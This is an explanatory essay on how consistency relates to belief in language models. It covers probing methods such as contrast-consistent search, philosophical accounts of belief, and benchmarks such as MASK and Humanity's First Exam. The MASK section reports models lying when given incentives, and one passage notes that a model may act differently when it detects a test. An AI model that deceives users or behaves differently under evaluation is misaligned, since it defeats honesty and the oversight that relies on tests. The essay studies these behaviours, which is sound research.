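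The researchers estimated α, β and the other quantities on one set of cases and made predictions for another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is chance.

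Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models in all three domains, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Giving each case two unobserved numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions. Capable models' decisions also contained little information about the true outcome beyond what was in z, so they nearly met Yamin and colleagues' first condition.

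For the best models, a single stated probability predicted decisions nearly as well as all the other answers combined, recovering over 90% of their concordance above chance. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, a recovery of 90% would mean that the stated probability alone gave 0.86. For weaker models, it recovered considerably less.

The stronger models also followed the instructions more closely. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, but the strongest models largely avoided these framing effects. Reluctance to bet could reflect a preference for avoiding losses rather than a different belief. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites related work in which models tended to use their own preferences when a user specified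 different ones.

### What a good fit can hide

A language model's answers can contradict each other and still have high concordance. Suppose the model states a 60% chance of disease but refuses a bet on disease that would gain it 2 points or lose it 1, which is worth taking at any probability above 33%. If it accepts such bets when it states more than 70% and refuses them otherwise, the fitted threshold for that prompt will be 70%. The statistical model will then predict every refusal correctly, so the contradiction will not lower the score.

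Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones, which is how they found the framing effects. They also ran a stricter test in which the formula used the instructed thresholds to predict decisions of a form, or in a domain, that it had not been fitted to. If a model were especially reluctant to bet, the formula would predict its bets poorly, because it could not learn that reluctance from the other forms of decision. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, the predictions were considerably worse than in the original test.

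The test also measures only a narrow kind of consistency, which is agreement between prompt formats. All 16 prompts about a patient concern whether that patient has kidney disease, so the test is similar to a graded test of paraphrase consistency. No prompt covers the probability that the patient does *not* have the disease, so a model could give 0.6 for the disease and 0.5 for its absence and still score perfectly. The test also leaves out other facts that should change with the diagnosis, which tests of implanted facts include.

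Every prompt also contains the full description of the case. A model could estimate the risk from the patient's age and medical history each time, without any prior opinion about the patient. The prompts encourage this by telling the model to write its reasoning before answering. Using the same method each time would be enough to produce a single z for each case. This regularity is useful, but it differs from a stored belief, such as that a swallow is not a fish, which a model has to supply from memory.

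### The model or the conversation as the believer

Anyone who combines answers from separate conversations assumes that the answers come from one believer. In an essay on whether language models have beliefs, Wilder lists three candidates for the believer: the model itself, the model with a particular system prompt, and the model with an entire conversation. If the model itself is the believer, incompatible answers in separate conversations show that its beliefs are incoherent, but if each conversation is a separate believer, they show a disagreement like one between two people.

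Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of future events, with each question in its own conversation or all the questions in a shared one. They tested three rules by checking whether the models gave equivalent descriptions equal probabilities, whether probabilities that should add up to 1 did, and whether the models ever gave an event a higher probability than another event it implied. With separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. With a shared conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

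Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation, shared across conversations, to apply them to. Their count may exaggerate the difference, because probabilities that sum to 1.01 are enough for a Dutch book, and random variation makes such small errors likely across separate conversations. GPT-OSS-120B was also very nearly coherent across separate sessions in Andrews and Sarkar's test, but every session included the same 60 days of stock returns, so the model could work out similar answers from the same data each time.

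*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an agent that gives a higher probability to "it will rain and be cold" than to "it will rain" has broken a rule of probability, even if the questions were asked in separate conversations. This is right if the same agent answered both questions, but whether it did is the point in dispute. Someone who relies on the forecasts has less reason to care whether the same agent answered, because bets based on the two answers would lose money either way.

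Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning it has already written in the conversation. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued from each passage five times and asked for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case. About half the variation among the answers to one case came from which passage they followed, and the rest came from sampling after the passage.

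Answers that continue from the same reasoning are therefore not independent evidence about the model. If the reasoning passage accounts for half the variance in the answers, 25 answers from five passages estimate the model's average only as precisely as about eight independent answers. A tester who repeats the whole prompt avoids this problem, but each of the 30 samples contains its own reasoning. Their average describes a population of conversations, and the model may not express that average opinion in any single one.

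In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict decisions made after another, so conversations with the same model had a good deal in common. Answers given after the same passage as the decision generally predicted it better, sometimes much better. The passage could explain this improvement without a belief that lasts inside the model, because it was in the prompt. If it contained an argument that a player was probably the werewolf, every later answer could draw on that argument.

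The figure of one half also does not show how far apart the answers were. Half of the variation could be a difference of 2 percentage points between passages or of 20, and only the 20-point difference would matter for most decisions. Neither model was among the strongest in the study.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, all with clear answers, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often took incompatible positions on subjects such as introspection and AI safety. It is therefore more reasonable to treat a model as having the same beliefs in every conversation when a leading model answers a settled question than when the model is fine-tuned, or when it makes a forecast that depends on which considerations it happens to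 write down first. For such a forecast, a tester can measure the model's opinion within one conversation by asking several questions after the same reasoning, and its opinion across conversations by starting a new conversation for each question.

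## Whether coherence is necessary or sufficient for belief

A contradiction between two answers matters more on some accounts of belief than on others. Philosophers who hold the three main accounts would disagree about a model that answered 30 times that a swallow is not a fish and 30 times that a swallow has gills.

### Three accounts of belief

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and feel as a believer of it typically would. Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading defender of this view, describes people who match only part of this pattern as in between believing and not believing. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Schwitzgebel's version of this idea for language models, called "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience. Part of the test for belief* is whether a model consistently answers in line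 with a claim when asked about it directly. Thirty identical answers would pass that part, but a dispositionalist who also looked at how the model reasons about swallows would probably call this an in-between case.

Ward and colleagues measured coherence using sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". When a model accepted the first two, they checked whether it also accepted the third. They found no clear trend across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, though Claude Instant 1.2 was both the most accurate and the most coherent. A model that said yes to everything would score perfectly on this measure. The researchers acknowledge that the results are evidence of belief only to someone who accepts question-answering as a test of belief.

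Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this view to ChatGPT. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that two of the view's founders, Donald Davidson and David Lewis, treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all. If a model contradicted itself on every subject, an interpreter would have no reason to prefer one account of its beliefs to another. David Chalmers uses the less demanding notion of a "quasi-belief", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a mind. A core of consistency is enough for quasi-beliefs, so a model that contradicted itself once about gills could still have quasi-beliefs about birds.

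Representationalists look for a state inside the system. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) defines this state as one that carries information, has content that can be true or false, and plays a certain role in how the system works. On this view, the two answers about swallows are only evidence of what is inside. The model might store two conflicting claims, or it might store one and produce the other through some flaw in how it answers.

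In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. They are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. They consider both interpretationism and representationalism and judge the evidence inconclusive.

### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

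Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside a model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe do not transfer well to models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They wrote this before Smolin and Wilder showed that a single latent belief predicts many of a capable model's decisions, so we may be able to learn more from behaviour than they expected.

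They propose four criteria for an internal state that deserves to count as belief-like.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on subjects the model should know about | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It obeys logic or probability, survives rewording and covers combined statements | It marks "A is left of B" as true and "B is right of A" as false |
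| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its answers | Changing the state does not change the answers |

A state can meet each of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief to different degrees. They do not expect perfect coherence, since people don't have it either. They require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why models perform so well, but they apply this requirement only to settled questions, since a tester cannot check accuracy on a question such as whether people have free will.

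A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has learned to detect truth. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined a probe that was over 80% accurate at separating true statements from false ones when none contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some retraining, so the probe had learned something other than truth.

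They illustrate use by imagining a change to a model's internal state that moves "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then advised someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that it relied on that state.

Self-consistency has almost no role in these criteria. A model computes its internal state for a given text before the software draws the next token at random, so a probe gives the same reading each time it is run on the same text, apart from rounding. A tester can learn more only by changing the sentence.

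### Whether a model ought to be coherent

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a language model that contradicts itself is irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, or whether standards of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

They argue that the answer depends on how the model was trained. Being false is enough to make a belief defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. If a model has learned only to continue text, its internal states need only help predict the next word, whether or not they are true. The text it learned from is also full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them may be doing what it was trained to do.

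Further training can add truth as a goal, for instance when human raters reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to models trained this way, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. They acknowledge that raters can reward only what they think is true, so the connection to truth may be too weak.

Even in these models, a contradiction is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to be coherent or may have accurately learned from incoherent text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control how coherent the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues describe related work in which they trained a model on partly artificial text and found that its probabilities tracked the text's incoherence. They take this as evidence that norms of rationality have some effect on models, but a model that only learned the frequencies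 in its text would show the same pattern.

They also define a model's credence, or strength of belief, in a claim p. Take the probabilities of all the ways the model could say yes or no to "Is it the case that p?" and calculate

credence in p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

If the model says yes with probability 0.45, says no with probability 0.05 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. A tester could estimate this number by asking the question repeatedly at temperature 1 and ignoring the evasive replies. Self-consistency would then measure how strongly a model believes something, and cross-question consistency would measure whether its beliefs fit together as they should. The model in the swallow example would have two strong beliefs that conflict.

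This definition works less well for uncertain matters. A model that judges rain 70% likely and always gives the more likely answer would answer yes every time, so the definition would assign it a credence of 1. Hofweber and colleagues also note that the definition will not work for a model that can lie.

Their case for coherent credences borrows a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. The proof scores each credence by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, so a lower total is better. In the earlier example, the credences to score are the model's 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain.

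| Credence in rain / no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.10 / 0.90 | 1.620 | 0.020 |

The second pair of credences is coherent and is more accurate than the first whether or not it rains. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. But the gain here is tiny, and the third pair, which is also coherent, is far less accurate than the first if it rains. If a model is meant to be accurate, that is a reason for its credences to be coherent, but coherence does little to make them accurate.

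### Believers who contradict themselves

Belief does not require perfect coherence, because people have beliefs without being perfectly coherent. Lewis gave an example in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three.

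Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations. No fragment contained all three claims, so he never believed the contradiction itself. On this account, coherence can still be a condition of belief, but it applies to each fragment rather than to everything a person believes.

Andy Egan argued that fragmentation can be useful to imperfect believers because it limits the damage one mistaken belief can do to the rest. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe people who cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" but can immediately say that "dreamt" is one. What these people know depends on what they are trying to do. Similarly, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

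Fragmentation also fits the model that used a false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another. It fits Subramaniam's finding that different instructions made contradictions more common, but it doesn't explain the contradictions that remained when the instructions were the same, unless the fragments are even smaller.

The main objection is that a belief explains very little if it never combines with other beliefs. People attribute beliefs to each other partly to predict what they will do next. If Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, and that he was walking along it towards the sunset, he should have expected to be heading west. But if a model's belief that swallows are not fish affects only its answer to that one question, the tester cannot use the belief to predict anything they did not already know. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Davidson thought such isolated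 states would not be beliefs at all.

A defender of fragmentation could also explain any set of answers by giving each its own fragment. To avoid this, the defender would have to specify in advance which situations activate which fragment. A tester could then check whether the answers within each situation fit together.

A model's fragments would also differ from Lewis's in how long a correction lasts. When Lewis noticed the conflict, he permanently changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west. Macaw also changed its answer about gills when its input included its earlier answer about fish. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model normally starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, so the contradiction would return in the next conversation.

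Belief therefore seems to require some coherence, but only enough for one answer to help predict others in similar situations. A model that contradicted itself once about whether swallows have gills could still have beliefs about swallows if its other answers about them were consistent with each other.

### Searching for belief by its coherence

Finding coherence might still be enough to identify a belief. This seems doubtful for people, since a reader of the Sherlock Holmes stories can answer hundreds of questions about the detective without contradiction while knowing that he never existed. But in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) thought that few features inside a language model other than truth would obey the rules of logic. They proposed a method based on this idea, called contrast-consistent search.

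1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's internal state for each text.
3. Subtract the average state of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the final word itself is less noticeable.
4. Train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the values in the internal state and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The two numbers for a question, p<sub>+</sub> for "yes" and p<sub>−</sub> for "no", should make the following loss as small as possible:

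[p<sub>+</sub> − (1 − p<sub>−</sub>)]² + min(p<sub>+</sub>, p<sub>−</sub>)²

The first term is zero when the numbers add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

This training uses no correct answers. It also leaves open whether a high number means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues took whichever reading was more accurate. They tested six models on 10 sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of these sets. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for any general preference for one answer. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%.

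In another test, the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. The probe could apparently find the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

### The counterexample

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. For a probe with p<sub>+</sub> = h and p<sub>−</sub> = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss while detecting only that property.

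A second proof covers probes that give intermediate values. Replacing both of a probe's numbers with 1 minus the original, for each question in any chosen set, reverses its answers to those questions but doesn't change its score under a slightly corrected version of the loss. Such replacements could therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for anything else with the same score.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including several on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes instead identified the random word perfectly. Both texts in a pair ended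 with the same word, so these probes must have responded to the combination of that word and the label "positive" or "negative", rather than to the word alone.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the label. In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half the probes predicted a wrong answer when the text was about a company, but they did well on other subjects.

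Two other methods, which look for prominent patterns and ignore coherence, also detected the random words and Alice's stated opinion. One of them generally made predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search. Contrast-consistent search may therefore have worked because truth was prominent in the test questions, with the coherence condition contributing little.

Burns answered the problem of unwanted features by arguing that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. Tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could be coherent.

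Stricter logical tests would not make coherence sufficient for belief. Ten unrelated claims can be true or false in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, all of them coherent. The rules for "and" and "or" determine the truth of compound statements from the truth values of the ten claims, but they don't determine those values. Rules about the world, such as that birds have no gills, would exclude many combinations, but a researcher would have to know the rules already. Even these rules would not exclude the beliefs of a well-informed character that the model was playing.

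*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, a LessWrong post, lists prominent features other than truth as its first challenge. It proposes finding several candidate features on hard questions, then choosing between them using easy questions with known answers. This would rule out a feature for the letter k, but not a feature such as "most educated people believe this", which would match the truth on easy questions but could differ from it on hard ones.

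### What other probes have found

Probes trained on correct answers have done better, and they also catch some errors that a model repeats in every sample. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that used the internal state of Llama-3-8B at its 12th layer to judge unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy. Truth was easiest to read in the early and middle layers, so a model that gives a false answer may still have represented the truth in an earlier layer.

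Friedman and Duede describe research that may explain the failure with negated sentences. It suggests that models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false in general, while the other depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could rely on the second direction and then fail on sentences containing "not".

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They used linear probes on both the main internal state that a model passes from layer to layer and its attention heads, which move information between tokens. They also used controls, which generally check that a probe has not just memorized its training labels.

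Large models did well on accuracy. When Mendozza and Søgaard pushed a model's internal state along the direction a probe had found, the model's behaviour reliably changed, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied subjects found directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. The researchers conclude that their findings support attributing beliefs to models on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play.

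This result is evidence against defining belief by coherence, since a state could guide behaviour and be mostly accurate while being only moderately coherent. It is weaker evidence that the state is a belief, because a change in behaviour does not show that the model used the state the way it would use a belief.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that pushing a model's internal state toward disbelief made it more likely to retract an answer it had just given. Instead of stopping after the answer, the model tended to first write down more information to check it, such as a person's birthplace. We would expect someone who doubts an answer to check and retract it, so this result fits the role of belief better than a general change in the output would.

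### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot settle what a model believes unless researchers also study its behaviour in many situations. A probe finds only the concept its designer thought to look for. Researchers probing a model that had learned the board game Othello got very different results depending on whether they classified the squares by colour or by player. Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect whether experts widely believe a statement, which would match the truth on most test sentences.

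They compare the problem to explaining flight by studying a single feather. The structure of a feather makes sense only after a biologist has seen that birds fly by flapping their wings. For language models, they propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, the type of request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model is given.

Behaviour has limits as evidence too. A model may act differently when it detects a test, and its descriptions of its own reasoning are often misleading, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. An internal measurement can help in such cases, but researchers must first compare it with behaviour to establish what it measures.

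Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while privately believing the opposite. An accepted claim can be accurate and fairly coherent, apply to many subjects and guide behaviour, so it could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

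Beliefs should change with the evidence but not with the situation, while what someone accepts can depend on what is at stake. A tester could give a model new evidence about swallows in one set of conversations, and in another keep the evidence the same but make the consequences of a wrong answer worse. If the model's answer about gills changed only when the consequences changed, it would look more like acceptance than belief.

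## How evaluations of honesty and knowledge use the two measures

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so an honesty test needs a working measure of belief, whichever philosophical account of belief is right.

### How MASK decides that a model has a belief

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark from 1,500 examples. Most of them centre on a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", which is true because the rate was 11.4%.

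1. Give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to say something false, such as a request for a press statement.
2. Remove the incentive and ask a neutral question about the proposition three times.
3. If the proposition has a yes/no answer, ask two more questions about related details.
4. Have another language model work out which answer each reply commits to, then compare the answers.

If the neutral answers disagree, or the model doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count the model's statement as a lie. They also avoid prompts that present new evidence, because a model convinced by the evidence would be stating its new belief rather than lying.

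Suppose one of the related questions is how many people in the US were poor in 2020. The right answer is about 37 million, while an answer of 8 million would put the poverty rate at about 2.4%. In the table, the model always writes in its press statement that the rate was below 5%.

| Neutral question, three times | Number of poor people | Verdict from repetition alone | Verdict with the related question |
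|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% every time | 37 million | Lie | Lie |
| Above 5% every time | 8 million | Lie | No belief |
| Below 5% every time | 37 million | Honest but wrong | No belief |
| Above 5% twice, below 5% once | Either | No belief | No belief |

The second row is debatable, because a person who remembers the poverty rate but is bad at estimating numbers of people can still lie about the rate, and the stricter test would miss that lie. But the stricter test also avoids classifying a model as lying based on an isolated answer.

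Three repetitions are also a weak test of self-consistency. A model that picks between two answers at random gives three matching answers 25% of the time, and one that favors one answer 80% of the time does so 52% of the time. If the random model also had to answer two yes/no questions consistently with its repeated answer, it would pass only about 6% of the time. Numerical propositions, such as the exact poverty rate, don't get the two extra questions, so the verdict on them depends on repetition.

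### How the belief test changes the honesty score

MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of examples in which the model lies. A "no belief" verdict therefore improves the score, and a model that contradicted itself on every neutral question would score 100%. The table shows some of the results, with "Neither" covering evasions, refusals and missing beliefs.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of honest and lying replies | Lied at least once in 10 runs |
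|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 35.8% |

The small Llama model lied in fewer examples than any other model tested, and in half as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But among examples where the model made a definite statement and the researchers could compare it with a belief, Llama lied in a larger share than Claude did.

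This affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that larger models are not more honest. Across 27 models, the correlation between the honesty score and training compute was −0.60. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples in which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. With a stricter score, which counts a lie if any of 10 runs contains one, the correlation disappeared. Some of the apparent decline in honesty therefore comes from small models failing the belief test.

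Larger models passed the belief test more often, which the researchers take as support for treating beliefs as a valid object of study. Greater accuracy could produce the same trend. Suppose a model always answers the neutral question correctly and has an independent 80% chance of answering each of the two related questions correctly. All its answers will then be right in 64% of cases. If the chance for each related question rises to 95%, all its answers will be right in about 90% of cases.

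The last column of the table uses repeated runs to measure lying instead of belief. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an independent 26.6% chance of lying in each run of every example, it would lie at least once in 10 runs on 95% of the examples. It did so on 42.1%, so its lies were concentrated on certain prompts.

Some of the mismatches may not be lies. The neutral questions come with a standard system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", whereas the prompts that create an incentive often assign the model a role. Subramaniam found that different instructions alone can make contradictions more common. A useful control would keep the role and remove the incentive. In a related check on GPT-4o, the researchers followed its statement with a question designed to take it out of its role and ask whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the clear cases. This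 is good evidence that the model could recognise the statements as false, though it may have worked that out only when asked.

The automatic verdicts also contain errors. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the final verdicts agreed 86.4% of the time.

### Repetition and variation in Humanity's First Exam

Tests of knowledge and skill have also begun to require repeated success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model passes a family only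 if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average. If GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, had an independent 97.8% chance of being right each time, it would pass about 70% of families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families.

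A model can fail a family because its answer changes between tries or because it always gets one variant wrong. The single-try and family scores limit how many failures each cause can explain, but they don't determine the exact split. Astra failed 7.6% of families. If it always got the same 2.2% of prompts wrong and the rest right, those errors could affect up to 8.8% of families, since each family has four prompts. Consistent errors on particular variants could therefore explain all the failures. But the scores would be almost identical if Astra got each prompt in 7.6% of the families wrong on 29% of tries and made no other errors. All the failures would then come from answers that change between tries.

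For Gemini 4 Carbon, repetition must explain part of the loss. The model passed 80.5% of families and failed 19.5%. It answered at least about 96% of single tries correctly, so prompts that it always got wrong could affect at most about 16% of families. The remaining 3.5 points or so must come from prompts that it got right only some of the time. A third score, the share of individual prompts that a model answers correctly four times out of four, would separate the two causes. The drop from single-try accuracy to this score comes from repetition, and the further drop to the family score comes from requiring success on all the variants.

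A model can fail a variant without contradicting itself. For example, it might correctly count four mugs without steam in one picture, then miscount six in another. The exam therefore measures how reliably a model applies a skill, which overlaps with paraphrase consistency only when nothing but the wording changes. Performance also depends heavily on vision. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image and that visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers.

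The 85.8% also doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam deliberately overrepresents questions that models tend to get wrong. It is also unclear whether people would do better under the same scoring rule. Faisal reports that the human raters were 90.8% accurate on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models. If errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time.

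### Checking answers that nobody can mark

Humanity's Last Exam needs a list of correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find mistakes without one. If a model is better at a task than any person, people may be unable to tell whether an answer is right but can still notice that two answers conflict. For example, a chess program should rate a position and its mirror image as equally good once neither player can castle.

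Forecasts pose a similar problem because the correct answers do not exist yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the inconsistency of a set of forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The trader bets through a logarithmic market maker, a program whose price moves as people buy, instead of at the fixed prices described earlier. With the market size set at $1, a trader who moves the price of an event from a to p gains ln(p/a) dollars if the event happens and ln[(1 − p)/(1 − a)] dollars if it doesn't.

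Suppose a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, and chooses p so that the total profit is the same either way. That profit is

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a))].

If a and b add up to 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. For the model that gave a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, V is about 0.0102, or about one cent. The benchmark counts a check as failed when V is at least 0.01, so this model would narrowly fail.

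The measure penalises the same excess more heavily near certainty. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12 also add to 1.1, but they give V = 0.045, more than four times as much. This is reasonable for rare events, where the difference between a 2% chance and a 12% chance can matter a great deal. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give the two cases the same score, because in both, changing each forecast by five percentage points would restore coherence.

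If two questions really are opposites and a model's probabilities for them don't add up to 1, at least one of the probabilities is wrong. Passing this check is weaker evidence, because a model that always answers 0.5 would pass too. Random variation can also cause failures. A model whose answers average 0.55 and 0.45 is coherent on average, but a tester who samples one answer to each question might get 0.60 and 0.50 and record a failure.

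### Whether more consistent models are better at philosophy

Consistency checks, which need no answer key, are more useful if consistent models also tend to be competent. Oesterheld tested this relationship in philosophy and other conceptual subjects, where people often disagree about the right answer but accept that two wordings of a question should get the same answer.

The experiment used LMCA, a dataset in which models score critiques of arguments. Oesterheld had models write 398 slightly reworded critiques and approved each one by hand. He then drew 20 to 40 scores for each wording and measured each model's inconsistency as the corrected gap described earlier divided by the variance of its scores. He compared this inconsistency with the model's error rate at ranking the critiques in the dataset. A positive correlation means that more consistent models tended to make fewer ranking errors.

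| What varied | Number compared | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, leaving out one outlier | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| The model, with the outlier | 33 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| The prompt and temperature, for GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| The prompt and temperature, for Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The outlier, a Qwen3 model, was about 10 times as inconsistent as the next-worst model. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was about the same with the outlier (0.35) as without it (0.36). The correlation across models therefore does not depend on excluding the outlier, but it is weak. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, was among the most consistent.

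Comparing different models also doesn't show whether consistency and competence are related independently of general capability, because more capable models may be better at everything. The experiments with one model at a time avoid this problem. The prompts that made GPT-5 Nano more consistent also tended to make it better at ranking critiques. Temperature varied along with the prompts, which Oesterheld calls arguably a mistake, but it had no significant relationship with either measure.

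A correlation of 0.24 helps little in choosing between two prompts. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more consistent of two random prompts would also be the better one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Measurement error probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is, since the confidence intervals for nearly all the prompts overlapped.

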